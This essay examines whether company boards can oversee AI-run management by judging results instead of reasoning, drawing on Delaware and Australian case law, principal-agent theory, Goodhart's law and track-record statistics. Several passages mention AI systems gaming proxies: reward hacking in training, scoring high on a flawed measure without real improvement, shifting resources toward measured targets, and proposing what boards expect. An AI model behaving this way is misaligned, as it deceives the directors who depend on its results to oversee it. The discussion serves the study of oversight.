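# Judging Corporate Strategies by Results When Directors Cannot Follow the Reasoning

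## What a board can check, and what the law asks of it

On behalf of shareholders, a company's board of directors appoints management, approves its largest decisions, oversees how it runs the business and dismisses it when the directors lose confidence in it. Management means whoever devises and carries out the strategy, usually a chief executive and a team of senior staff. Most directors of large listed companies come from outside the company, and are called outside or independent directors in America and non-executives in Britain and Australia. They hold the post part-time, usually alongside other work, and a typical board meets perhaps six to ten times a year.

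Companies have begun to give AI systems parts of management's work, including investment, pricing and strategy. If the systems become good enough, directors will face proposals whose analysis they cannot follow, and the natural fallback is to judge those proposals by their results. Whether a board can oversee a company that way is partly a legal question but mostly an empirical one.

### What directors see, and who shows it to them

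Directors receive a pack of papers before each board meeting. The average pack is now 220 pages, 27 percent longer than in 2019, according to Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI*. Board Intelligence sells software for boards, so it has some interest in reporting a large number. At two minutes a page, a pack of that length takes more than seven hours to read, not including time to check its contents.

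In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, sued the directors and senior executives of the casino company Star Entertainment. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia observed that directors practice a kind of triage when they read board packs, according to *AI and board reporting*, a commentary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors. They read what looks central, scan what looks material and assume that somebody would have highlighted anything truly alarming. Lee also suggested that packs swell because including a paper protects whoever prepared it from later criticism. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Star's directors told the court that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly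 when critical papers arrived minutes before it started.

The length of the board pack is probably a smaller problem than the fact that management writes it. The law firm Corrs points out in *Information oversight and modern duty of care* that managers select, interpret and condense information before it reaches directors. Outside auditors check the yearly accounts, investors set the share price, and a board can hire its own advisers. But most of the "results" that a board sees are figures that management chose, calculated and presented, so they may be no easier to check than management's reasoning.

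For example, Star's largest "junket" customer, a business that brings high-spending gamblers to a casino, was Suncity. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$4 billion in 2018 and A$5.9 billion in 2019. Turnover is not profit, but a director who looked only at the growth would have seen no cause for concern. The turnover figures did not show that, over the same years, customers were using China UnionPay bank cards to gamble, which the card company prohibited, and Star was making misleading statements to its own bank about it.

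### A deal that no director can follow

Suppose a listed manufacturer has a market value of $10 billion and an AI system does most of its management. The system sets prices, plans production and allocates investment, and a few human executives sign the documents that require a signature. It now proposes that the company buy a rival for $4 billion. The rival's market value is $3 billion, so the deal makes sense only if the two businesses are worth at least $1 billion more together than apart. The system forecasts that they are, and that the gain will be clear within five years. Its analysis rests on thousands of interacting assumptions about customers, competitors and costs, and no director can follow it well enough to identify where it might be wrong. The system has made twelve smaller purchases before, and nine of them have so far earned more than they cost.

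Directors who judge by reasoning assess the analysis before they approve or reject the purchase. They ask which assumption affects the forecast most, and why the rival's shareholders would sell if the gain is so obvious. Directors who judge by results do not assess the analysis. They approve the thirteenth purchase because nine of the previous twelve succeeded, and they replace the system if its record turns bad.

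The trouble is the feedback lag, the time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was good. Here it is five years, and the vote is this month. So the board needs a proxy, something measurable now that can stand in for the thing it cares about. It has three obvious ones:

- **The share price.** When the company announces the deal, investors with money at stake revise what they will pay for its shares. The legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon has argued that informative share prices are a large part of what makes oversight by outside directors workable.
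- **Targets that the board chooses.** The directors might demand $300 million a year in cost savings by the third year, and tie management's pay or survival to it.
- **A backtest**, which is a calculation of how a strategy would have done on past data. The board could have someone run the system's method on the acquisitions of the last twenty years and see whether the deals it favors did better than the rest.

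A board can have a backtest before it votes. It usually sees the market's reaction after it has signed, when backing out is expensive, and it gets the savings figure years later.

A board can also pay for a second opinion on the reasoning, from an investment bank or another AI system. That helps if the directors can follow it. If they cannot, they have to decide whether to trust the adviser, and will probably go by its record.

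### How far companies have gone

The manufacturer is an extreme case, and surveys describe more limited use of AI. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, collects several in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a published lecture. In March 2025 the Institute of Directors in Britain found that 62.5 percent of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only "sometimes". In a PwC survey of 638 directors in the United States that year, 35 percent said their boards used AI in their oversight role. Executives seem to trust the advice AI gives them. In a study by the software company SAP, cited in the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*, about 74 percent had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends.

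Other surveys give higher numbers for directors. Shadow AI Watch, an unsigned website on AI governance, cites one by the board-software firm OnBoard in which 69 percent of more than 500 board professionals had used AI for board work in the previous six months. In another, by the Diligent Institute and *Corporate Board Member*, half of US public-company directors used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 22 percent of boards had a formal AI policy. OnBoard and Diligent both sell to boards, which may explain some of the gap with PwC. The questions also differ. A director who puts the board papers into a chatbot before a meeting counts as a user in a survey of individual use, but not in one about what the board does collectively. AICD cites Canadian research in which 86 percent of directors said that AI was not yet a regular part of strategy discussions.

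Most of those figures date from 2025 and are probably low by now. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49 percent said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April that it uses an AI agent to plan agendas and analyze material before high-level meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board. SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but the fund has kept SKAI on as a pilot.

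A company could also end up in the manufacturer's position without choosing it. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a tool managers adopt to support a decision can end up determining it, because the people around the tool defer to its output and the human signature becomes a formality. The approvals and audit trail still look fine, so the board may believe it is judging managers' reasoning when the managers have none of their own to offer.

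### Why courts look at the process

Company law gives directors a lot of room to be wrong. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not substitute their own view for the board's so long as the directors acted in good faith, with reasonable care and in the honest belief that they were serving the company (Montagnani and Passador, 2026, *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*). The courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, developed the rule, and Australia has a version in its Corporations Act.

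Whether directors get the protection depends on how they made the decision. Directors who informed themselves and acted honestly owe the shareholders no damages, even if the manufacturer's purchase is a disaster. A careless vote is still careless if the purchase makes a large profit, though few shareholders will sue in that case.

Judges have several reasons for not judging directors by outcomes. One is that a judge sees a decision only after it has gone wrong, when it is hard not to count the failure against the people who made it (psychologists call this outcome bias). Lee thought that parts of ASIC's case against Star's directors had this problem, and that several of the alleged warning signs were visible only in hindsight. The Nightly's *Court rules former Star Casino CEO Matt Bekier broke law* quotes his holding that a court should judge directors on "the snapshot of knowledge and perspective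 then available". Another reason is that courts are poorly equipped to make some business judgments. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware wrote in the RJR Nabisco litigation of 1989, in a passage that Bell cites, that deciding how much information to gather is itself a judgment of this kind. Finally, directors who had to pay for every loss would turn down risks that shareholders would happily take, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

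Hindsight can mislead boards as well as courts, because the outcome of a purchase depends partly on luck. But a court usually reviews a single decision, whereas a board may have dozens or hundreds from the same system, and luck averages out over enough of them. How many the board needs is a statistical question, and nine successes out of twelve may not be enough.

### Informed directors: *Van Gorkom* and section 141(e)

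The Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* shows the limit of this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated a sale of the company at $55 a share, about 48 percent above the last market price. The board approved the sale at a meeting of about two hours, after Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no valuation study and had not had time to read the merger agreement. A majority of the judges found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about what the company was worth. The majority held that the premium over the market price was one reason to favor the sale, but could not show that the price was fair without other sound valuation evidence. The decision is therefore a precedent against a board that offers the share price as its only evidence.

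The court did not require much of the directors. They could have asked how Van Gorkom arrived at $55, read the agreement, and had the company's own finance staff estimate what the company was worth. The majority said expressly that the law does not require an outside valuation. Directors also face less financial risk now. In 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt charter provisions that protect directors from damages for carelessness alone, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies did so.

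Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Trans Union's directors invoked this section and lost. The court held that Van Gorkom's talk had too little substance to count as a report, and that blind reliance is not reliance in good faith.

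The statute lists people and records, and an AI system is neither an officer nor an employee. The manufacturer's finance chief is an officer, so her report on the proposed purchase fits the section on its face. But if she cannot follow the analysis either, she is only passing on a conclusion, which is uncomfortably close to the twenty-minute presentation at Trans Union. She could do better by reporting results, including how the system performed in the company's tests and how its earlier purchases turned out.

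### *ASIC v Bekier*

In the Australian case, managers had kept information from the board. On 5 March 2026 Lee found that Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and its former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care and diligence by failing to deal properly with the risks around Suncity and the bank cards and failing to bring them to the board. He cleared all seven non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Bekier* reports that in June he fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000 and disqualified them for six and seven years respectively. Both executives were appealing the findings, while ASIC accepted the result for the non-executive directors.

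Lee restated settled law on reliance, and *Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, reproduces the main passages. Directors may rely on what management tells them without verifying it, but they must enquire once they learn something that would make a prudent person suspicious. In lines that Bell quotes, Lee added that directors cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to an important matter that falls to the board. Spending $4 billion on a rival is surely such a matter for a company worth $10 billion. Bekier tried to use the business judgment rule for part of his own conduct and failed, because on his own evidence he had never considered the matter and so had made no judgment for the rule to protect.

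The outside directors won largely because of what they had not known. According to the judgment's summary, which appears in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), it is irrelevant what a reasonable officer would have done with information the real officer never had. Mallesons also stress that much depended on how ASIC had framed its claims. But Lee read the board's minutes with "a sense of disquiet" and found little sustained questioning in them where the risks were obvious.

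Nobody's liability in the case depended on Lee's remarks about AI, and they do not bind later courts, but they are the first that an Australian court has made about AI in the boardroom. Lee rejected information overload as an excuse, because a board controls what it receives and its members must read and understand it. He saw nothing wrong with directors using AI to help them do that, though he wrote that technology "cannot displace judgment". He objected to directors relying privately on AI summaries without an agreed policy. He wanted managers to be open about how they condensed the papers, and directors to be open about how they digested them.

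Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation. The Australian rule requires a rational belief that the decision is in the company's interests. The belief has to be the director's own and have some arguable reasoning behind it, even if that reasoning is unconvincing. A separate provision presumes that reliance on advice was reasonable, but only if the director made an "independent assessment" of the advice. Bell asked how anyone could do that when neither the data nor the reasoning behind the advice is knowable.

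He has blind adoption in mind, however, and a board can judge by results without adopting advice blindly. A director who says "nine of this system's twelve purchases have paid off, and auditors whom I chose checked the count" is offering an argument. The argument is about the system and not the rival company, but it might well satisfy the wording of the rational-belief test. It is much less clear whether a court would also accept it as an independent assessment of the advice.

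### Does the rule need a human judgment to protect?

Montagnani and Passador think the problem extends beyond the wording of particular statutes. Courts defer to directors because directors have the information, understand the context and hold the discretion, and so are mainly responsible for making the decisions they answer for. Those reasons no longer hold when an opaque system produces the decision. Deference therefore makes sense only where AI informs human judgment without replacing it. Otherwise, they argue, the rule of deference protects directors who have abdicated their role. They would keep the rule and add no new duties, but would have courts look for signs of real engagement, such as records of the board's deliberations and procedures for escalating anomalous outputs.

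This argument concerns what would justify deference, not what courts have held. One objection is that directors have always approved things they could not follow. The board of a mining company, for example, cannot redo the geology. Montagnani and Passador grant that directors may delegate technical work, but answer that relying on algorithms differs in kind because it can take the judgment itself away from the board. That seems right for the manufacturer, whose system chose the target, the price and the timing, but less right for a system that only estimates ore reserves. They partly recognize a weakness in their own remedy when they warn that procedural rules can reduce oversight to paperwork. A company can easily produce a file of deliberation records and escalation procedures without anyone having understood the deal.

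In a Board Agenda article, the governance professors Nada and Andrew Kakabadse distinguish being accountable from being answerable. Directors are accountable for a decision if their names are on it. They are answerable if one of them can explain in plain language why it was justified, even when it later proves to be a mistake. The manufacturer's directors could be answerable for trusting the system, but not for the purchase.

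### Lawful and effective are separate questions

A board that relies on results, through a competent officer's report and with some independent checking, probably keeps its legal protection in Delaware. In Australia, a board that did only this would risk losing that protection. Legal protection, or the lack of it, does not show whether the board's method can distinguish a good acquisition from a bad one. Trans Union's directors breached their duty in a sale that paid shareholders 48 percent more than the market price. On the case that ASIC brought, the court found that Star's outside directors had met their duty during a period when the company was misleading its bank.

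## Economic theory: when results can stand in for understanding

Economists would call the manufacturer's board a principal, because it relies on an agent (management) that knows more than the board does and may have different goals. They have studied this relationship since the 1970s, largely by asking how the agent behaves once it knows what the principal can see. In some of their models, a board does better by looking only at results. Others explain why such a board would do badly on a decision like the $4 billion purchase.

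### Watching choices can make them worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between observing an agent's choice and observing its consequence. Observing the consequence helps the principal, but observing the choice as well can hurt the principal, because an agent who wants to look able will make the choice people expect from an able agent, even when his own information favors a different one.

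Prat's worked example can be applied to acquisitions. Half of all managers are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the manager, knows which kind a given manager is. Half of all targets are worth buying. A good manager always recognizes a target worth buying but is right about a poor one only half the time. A bad manager is right half the time about any target. The manager cares only about how likely the board thinks he is to be good, and the board eventually learns whether buying was the right decision.

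Suppose the board sees the manager's recommendation and expects him to say what he believes. If the target was worth buying, the board's estimate that he is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if he said "buy" and drops to zero if he said "don't buy", because a good manager never misses such a target. If the target was not worth buying, the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever he said, because good and bad managers are wrong about such targets equally often. Saying "buy" is therefore never worse for his reputation and sometimes better, so he says it whatever he believes. The board then learns nothing from the recommendation about the target or about him, and half of the decisions are right.

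If the board sees only whether the decision turned out right, its estimate rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 2/5 after a failure. The manager therefore does best by being right as often as he can, so he follows his own judgment, and 5/8 of the decisions are right. The board gets better decisions and learns something about the manager.

The result depends on good managers being better at spotting good targets than poor ones. If a good manager could also spot a poor target at least three times in four, managers would still make honest recommendations while the board watched, and the board would gain by watching. Prat finds some support for the theory in a 1992 comparison of American funds by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. Pension funds, whose sponsors have professionals question the fund managers about strategy, seemed to earn less on their shares than mutual funds, whose investors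 mostly look at yearly returns. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Something similar can happen with an AI system even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If a developer keeps the versions whose proposals boards approve, the remaining versions will tend to propose what boards expect from a capable system.

A board would find this argument hard to use, though. Directors who must vote on a purchase cannot avoid seeing it, and they see it years before its consequences, which is the worst order in Prat's model. In that model, only the fear of a visible failure keeps the agent from conforming, so the less likely the board is to see the consequences in time, the less of the choice it should see. Prat concludes that a principal should not learn of an action, or even of the intention to act, before its consequences are visible. The manufacturer's board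 might be able to follow that rule for thousands of small pricing decisions, which it could leave alone and judge by the quarter's profit, but it can't do so for the purchase.

### Knowing less can make a threat credible

A board that judges by results has to be willing to act on bad ones. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that easier access to information about an agent's performance can make a principal's threats less credible and so weaken the agent's incentives.

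In an invented example, half of all chief executives are able. Able ones succeed 80 percent of the time if they work hard and 40 percent if they coast. The rest succeed 20 percent of the time however hard they work. The board cannot observe effort, and any replacement has an even chance of being able.

If the board sees only results and expects able executives to work hard, a failure lowers its estimate of the chance that the incumbent is able from 50 to 20 percent. A replacement is more likely to be able, so the board dismisses the incumbent. This takes no resolve, because dismissal is by then in the board's interest. Coasting would raise an able executive's risk of dismissal from 20 to 60 percent, which gives able executives a good reason to work.

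If the board now receives an accurate report on the executive's ability, it will keep an able executive even after a failure, because a replacement has only an even chance of being as good. An able executive can predict that his job is safe whether he works or not, so he makes less effort.

The drawback of staying ignorant is that the board dismisses one in five of the able executives who worked hard, because they were unlucky. Prat describes this as a trade-off between discipline and sorting. An ignorant board gets more work out of its managers but is worse than an informed one at telling which managers are good.

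The argument also works only if the agent minds being dismissed. An AI system may not, although the company that sells it presumably does. The point that a board may accept management's excuses when it can follow them carries over more easily. The manufacturer's directors could not follow the system's account of why a purchase failed, so they would probably find it easier to stick to a rule such as replacing the system if three of its next ten purchases fail.

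### What the reasoning adds to the results

The informativeness principle, which Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability*, weighs against these two arguments. Suppose the board observes a result x but not management's action a. It could also observe a second signal y, such as an assessment of management's reasoning. Holmström showed that y allows a better pay contract if and only if it carries information about a that x does not. In symbols, y is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a), so that a affects only the factor without y. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for a.

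Burglary insurance is a case where the second signal adds nothing. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström considers a homeowner whose locks affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes. Because the size of the loss adds no evidence about the locks beyond the break-in itself, the best policy charges a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest.

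The reasoning behind a strategy usually contains information about management that the result does not. Suppose a purchase succeeds 60 percent of the time after careful analysis and 40 percent after careless analysis. Success is then 1.5 times as likely if management was careful, so on its own it points to care. The board also hires a reviewer who can follow only part of the analysis and who raises an alarm over 60 percent of careless proposals and 30 percent of careful ones. For a given level of care, her alarm is unrelated to the outcome. The probability of both an alarm and a success is 0.18 under careful management (0.6 × 0.3) and 0.24 under careless management (0.4 × 0.6), so the two together point to carelessness. Even a partial review can therefore reverse the conclusion a board would draw from the result alone.

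A board can therefore rely on results alone only if, once it has them, no affordable assessment of the reasoning would change its mind. This condition plausibly holds for a system that has made 10,000 pricing decisions. But when a board votes on a single purchase whose result won't be known for five years, any information about the reasoning is worth something.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result in this field, but Holmström's theorem doesn't show how much is gained by using an informative signal, and it assumes that the signal costs nothing. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gain from more precise performance measures can fall toward zero as the conflict between principal and agent gets milder. Holmström also mentions a cheaper arrangement, in which the principal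 investigates only after a sufficiently bad result. Directors would have much less to read, but this arrangement fails against tail risk because results look fine until the loss occurs.

The principle is compatible with Prat's result that extra information can do harm, because the two results rest on different assumptions about what the board can commit to. Holmström's principal signs a contract in advance that fixes how each signal will affect pay, whereas Prat's cannot and forms an opinion of the agent from whatever comes to light. Real boards are in between, since they can write a bonus formula but can hardly promise not to think less of a chief executive. A board that wants to benefit from reading the analysis without encouraging conformity would have to decide beforehand how it will use what it reads. For example, it could ask a reviewer to look for errors and never to say whether the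 strategy is conventional.

### A reward for one task takes effort from another

Results usually cover only part of what a board wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

After the manufacturer buys its rival, management must cut costs, which the board can measure precisely, and keep the rival's engineers productive, which the board cannot measure at all. In this example, management will put in 10 units of attention without a bonus and divide them however the board asks. The gain from the merger, in hundreds of millions of dollars, is the square root of the product of the attention on costs and the attention on engineers, so there is no gain if either job gets no attention.

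On a fixed salary, management spends 5 units of effort on each job, and the gain is √(5 × 5) = 5, or $500 million. If the board adds a bonus for every unit spent on cutting costs, management works harder, say 12 units in total. But any unit spent on the engineers forfeits a bonus, so management spends all 12 on cutting costs. The gain falls to √(12 × 0) = 0, even though the board is paying for more effort.

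The numbers are extreme because the two jobs compete for exactly the same attention and both are essential. Holmström and Milgrom also derive a more general rule. If management is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × d. B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the company, and d is how much attention leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Say a unit of the measured task, costs, is worth $3 million, a unit of the unmeasured task, engineers, is worth $4 million, and d is one half. The best bonus is then $1 million per unit, a third of what the measured task is worth. If d is one, the formula gives a negative number, and the board should pay no bonus. If the tasks help each other, d is negative, and the bonus should be larger than $3 million.

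The theory fits the American fast-food chains that Holmström and Milgrom discuss. A franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of a restaurant's sales after royalties, while the salaried manager of a near-identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no incentive pay. Franchisees also own the long-run value of the business, so they have a reason not to run it down for this year's profit. Giving a strong sales bonus to a salaried manager, who has no such reason, would be dangerous. A company's executives are closer to the salaried manager, unless they hold a lot of shares that they cannot sell for years.

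The argument applies to an AI system, even though it doesn't get tired or dislike work, as long as it can move a limited resource, such as money, staff or computing time, from what the board doesn't measure to what it does. Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This may be easier to do with AI systems than with people. The manufacturer could let one system set prices and judge it by results, and use a separate system, with no numerical target, for acquisitions.

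### Why an uninformed board says yes

A board has the legal right to reject the purchase, but it may not be able to use that right well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever has the information. Its first example is a board and its management.

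In the model there are several projects, and at least one would be a disaster for the board. With probability p, the board learns what every project is worth and picks its own favorite, worth B. Otherwise it has only management's proposal. With probability q, management knows what the projects are worth and proposes its own favorite, which is worth a fraction c of B to the board on average. Aghion and Tirole call c the congruence between the two sides. Ignoring the cost of becoming informed, the board can expect pB + (1 − p)qcB.

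Suppose the best project is worth $1 billion, the board is informed 10 percent of the time, management is informed 90 percent of the time, and congruence is 0.6. The board expects $586 million, of which $486 million comes from proposals it approved without understanding them. If it rejected everything it didn't understand, it would expect only $100 million, and picking a different project blindly might be a disaster. Approval is therefore the rational choice, and directors who rubber-stamp need not be lazy or captured. Lack of time makes rubber-stamping more common. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved are usually forced to approve it. Star's directors, who received their board papers at the last minute, were in a similar position.

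A board gets some benefit from being less informed. Management works harder at finding projects when it expects the board not to overrule it, so a less informed board sees more proposals, but it has less control over which ones go ahead.

The case for blind approval depends on congruence, and the model assumes that management's favorite project is never bad for the board on balance. The $4 billion purchase could easily be. Suppose the deal creates gains of $1.5 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't. After the $1 billion premium, the company makes $500 million or loses $1 billion, so blind approval makes money on average only if the chance of success is above two thirds. Nine successes out of twelve is 75 percent, slightly above that threshold, but this record supports approval only if small purchases are a fair guide to a very large one.

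*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) considers a boss who knows only how past projects paid off, and so can only approve every project or veto every project. Approving everything is more likely to be the better policy when interests usually align and the occasional bad project does little harm. Routine decisions by a well-designed system might meet both conditions, but the purchase does not meet the second.

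Measuring results better can even make the board less informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a stronger bonus for profitable projects makes management more likely to have something to propose and gives the board less reason to investigate. Management's real authority grows for both reasons. They use this to explain how General Electric managed its businesses in the 1980s. Headquarters left the mature businesses mostly alone and relied on strict budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aircraft engines, aerospace and medical equipment, where results were too uncertain to reward with bonuses. A board could do the same, as long as it has somebody who can understand the uncertain businesses.

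### Financial and strategic control

Management researchers made a related prediction on different grounds. *A New Perspective On Governance Structure Changes and Strategic Change* summarizes Baysinger and Hoskisson's 1990 distinction between strategic and financial control. Under strategic control, directors judge whether a plan was desirable in the first place and how far management achieved its strategic aims. Under financial control, they check whether management hit its financial targets. The distinction is close to the one between judging by reasoning and judging by results.

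Baysinger and Hoskisson argued that a board's make-up influences whether it judges managers on their strategy or on financial results. Outside directors know less about the business, so they rely on financial targets. These targets don't distinguish a bad bet from a good bet that failed. Managers get blamed for both, so they avoid risky projects that take years to pay off, such as research and development.

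Later tests mostly agree. *Board Characteristics, Managerial Controls and Corporate Strategy* (Beekun and colleagues, 1998) studied American hospitals. Boards that met the chief executive infrequently, or had no strategic planning committee, tended to put more weight on outcomes. Hospitals whose boards put more weight on outcomes tended to follow more cautious strategies. Baysinger, Kosnik and Turk had found in 1991 that large American companies with more insiders on their boards spent more on research and development. Both findings are correlations, and a hospital in a quiet market, for example, might follow a cautious strategy and also see little need for frequent meetings. But the hospital study measured the board's choice of controls, the step between board characteristics and strategy that studies of board composition usually have to assume.

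The theory suggests that these boards are making a mistake, because pay should depend less on results when the results are noisier. In the simplest model in Holmström's lecture, the agent should receive a share of each extra dollar equal to 1 / (1 + rvk), where r is his aversion to risk, v is the variance of the luck in his results, and k is how steeply the cost of effort rises. If r and k are both 1, a variance of 1 gives him half of each extra dollar, and a variance of 9 gives him a tenth. Boards that lack information seem to rely on results regardless of how noisy they are, because they have little else to judge by.

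Comparing management with its peers removes some of the noise from its results. The manufacturer's board could compare the system's purchases with those of other companies in the same years, so that it doesn't credit the system for a rising market. Holmström warns against taking this too far. If an oil company removes the effect of the oil price from its executives' pay entirely, they lose the incentive to consider that price when they invest.

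### The arithmetic of Goodhart's law

A board also has to choose between strategies and between systems, and a proxy can mislead it in those choices even if nobody responds to incentives. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once people or systems are selected or rewarded on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. A short calculation shows the simplest version of the law.

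Each strategy has a true value, and the board sees a score equal to the true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. If a strategy scores 4, the board has no reason to expect more of one than of the other, because both have the same distribution and count equally toward the score. The two expectations must add up to 4, so the board should expect a true value of 2, half the score.

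With unequal variances, the expected value is the score multiplied by V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true value and E is the variance of the error. If the error has three times the variance of the value, a score of 4 means an expected value of 1. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing the top scorer is still right. The board just has to mark the score down, which it can do with a rough idea of the two variances.

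When a board picks the best of twenty systems by their scores, the winner's score is partly luck. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They also describe three other variants, which marking down the score doesn't fix.

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, but the selected case lies far outside that range. The manufacturer's system may have learned from purchases of $50 million to $300 million that those with larger savings on factories and offices tend to create more value. At $4 billion, the competition authorities may intervene, the rival's best customers may leave and the integration may overwhelm the staff, none of which would show up in the record of small purchases.

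The causal variant occurs when the proxy and the goal move together without the proxy causing the goal. Well-run factories tend to keep few parts in stock because their suppliers are reliable and their planning is good. If a board notices this pattern and rewards factories for keeping fewer parts, the badly run factories will cut their stock too and run out of parts.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who has their own aims and knows what the proxy is. If managers will keep their jobs only if the merger saves $300 million, they can count cuts that the rival had already planned as merger savings. Holmström's lecture describes a real case at the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers under daily sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts counted as sales but earned the bank almost nothing. AI systems in training can similarly find ways to score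 well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

The finding that a higher score always means a higher expected value depends on the normal distribution. Normal errors have light tails, so very large ones are extremely rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are still rare, but much less so, and a single one can outweigh everything else.

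Suppose 99 percent of strategies have the same normal error as before, with a variance of 1 for both value and error. The other 1 percent contain a serious mistake, such as a bug in the accounts, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. A strategy that scores 4 now has an expected value of 1.9, close to the 2 it would have if all errors were normal. But a strategy that scores 6 has an expected value of 0.3 instead of 3, and at a score of 8 the expected value is below 0.1. A board that picked the highest score would do much worse than one that picked a 4, because almost every score of 8 comes from a serious mistake.

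This mixture only imitates a heavy tail. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso analyze the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies AI systems trained on an imperfect measure of quality, with a penalty for departing from their original behavior. If the measure's errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, optimizing the measure harder still improves true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can score arbitrarily high while being no better than it was before training. The measures the researchers tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

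How far a board can trust an extreme score depends on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. Business has some enormous successes, and where those are more common than enormous measurement errors, an extreme score may well be real. Directors can't tell from the scores alone which is more common, but before choosing a strategy they could have someone look for errors in how the top-scoring ones got their scores.

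Heavy tails can also make a disaster weak evidence of bad management. Holmström's lecture describes an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which the luck in an agent's results is normally distributed. A terrible result is then overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked, and a principal who punishes only terrible results, but very severely, can get close to the ideal outcome. If the luck has heavy enough tails, a terrible result is almost as likely under careful management as under careless. The board may still want to dismiss management after a disaster, but it would have learned very little about whether management was at fault.

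## Statistical theory: how long a track record is needed and whether it can be faked

A board that judges management by its record must work out how much of the record is luck. Fund investors have the same problem but much better data, because a fund's results are measured daily, in money, and can be compared with the return on a market index. Their standard calculation gives an idea of how long a board might have to wait to tell skill from luck.

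### How many years it takes to rule out luck

The calculation starts from the information ratio, which is a manager's average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. Standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around their average. A fund that beats its index by an average of 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 4 percent, has a ratio of 0.5.

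Averaging over more years doesn't change the expected 2 percent, but it shrinks the luck in the average. After T years, the standard deviation of the average is 4 percent divided by √T. Dividing the average by its own standard deviation gives the t-statistic:

t = information ratio × √T

Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they rule out luck, because a manager with no skill gets that far only about once in 44 tries. If the ratio of excess return to volatility is 0.5, t reaches 2 after 16 years. A strategy that beats its benchmark by 5 percent a year with volatility of 25 percent has a ratio of only 0.2, so it needs 100 years.

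These figures are optimistic, because a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a t of at least 2 after 16 years. The record will fall below its expected value half the time through bad luck. The board would need about 32 years of results to have a four-in-five chance of recognizing this manager's skill.

A ratio of 0.5 is also fairly good by the standards of real funds. Morgan Stanley's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* gives the ratios of nearly 1,900 American share funds over the three years to March 2020. The average was −0.20, and the best quarter of the funds averaged 0.87, which over three years is a t of only 1.5. If every fund's true ratio had been −0.20, the best quarter would still have averaged about 0.53 by luck alone. Some of the differences between funds were therefore probably real, although funds that hold similar shares tend to be lucky or unlucky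 together.

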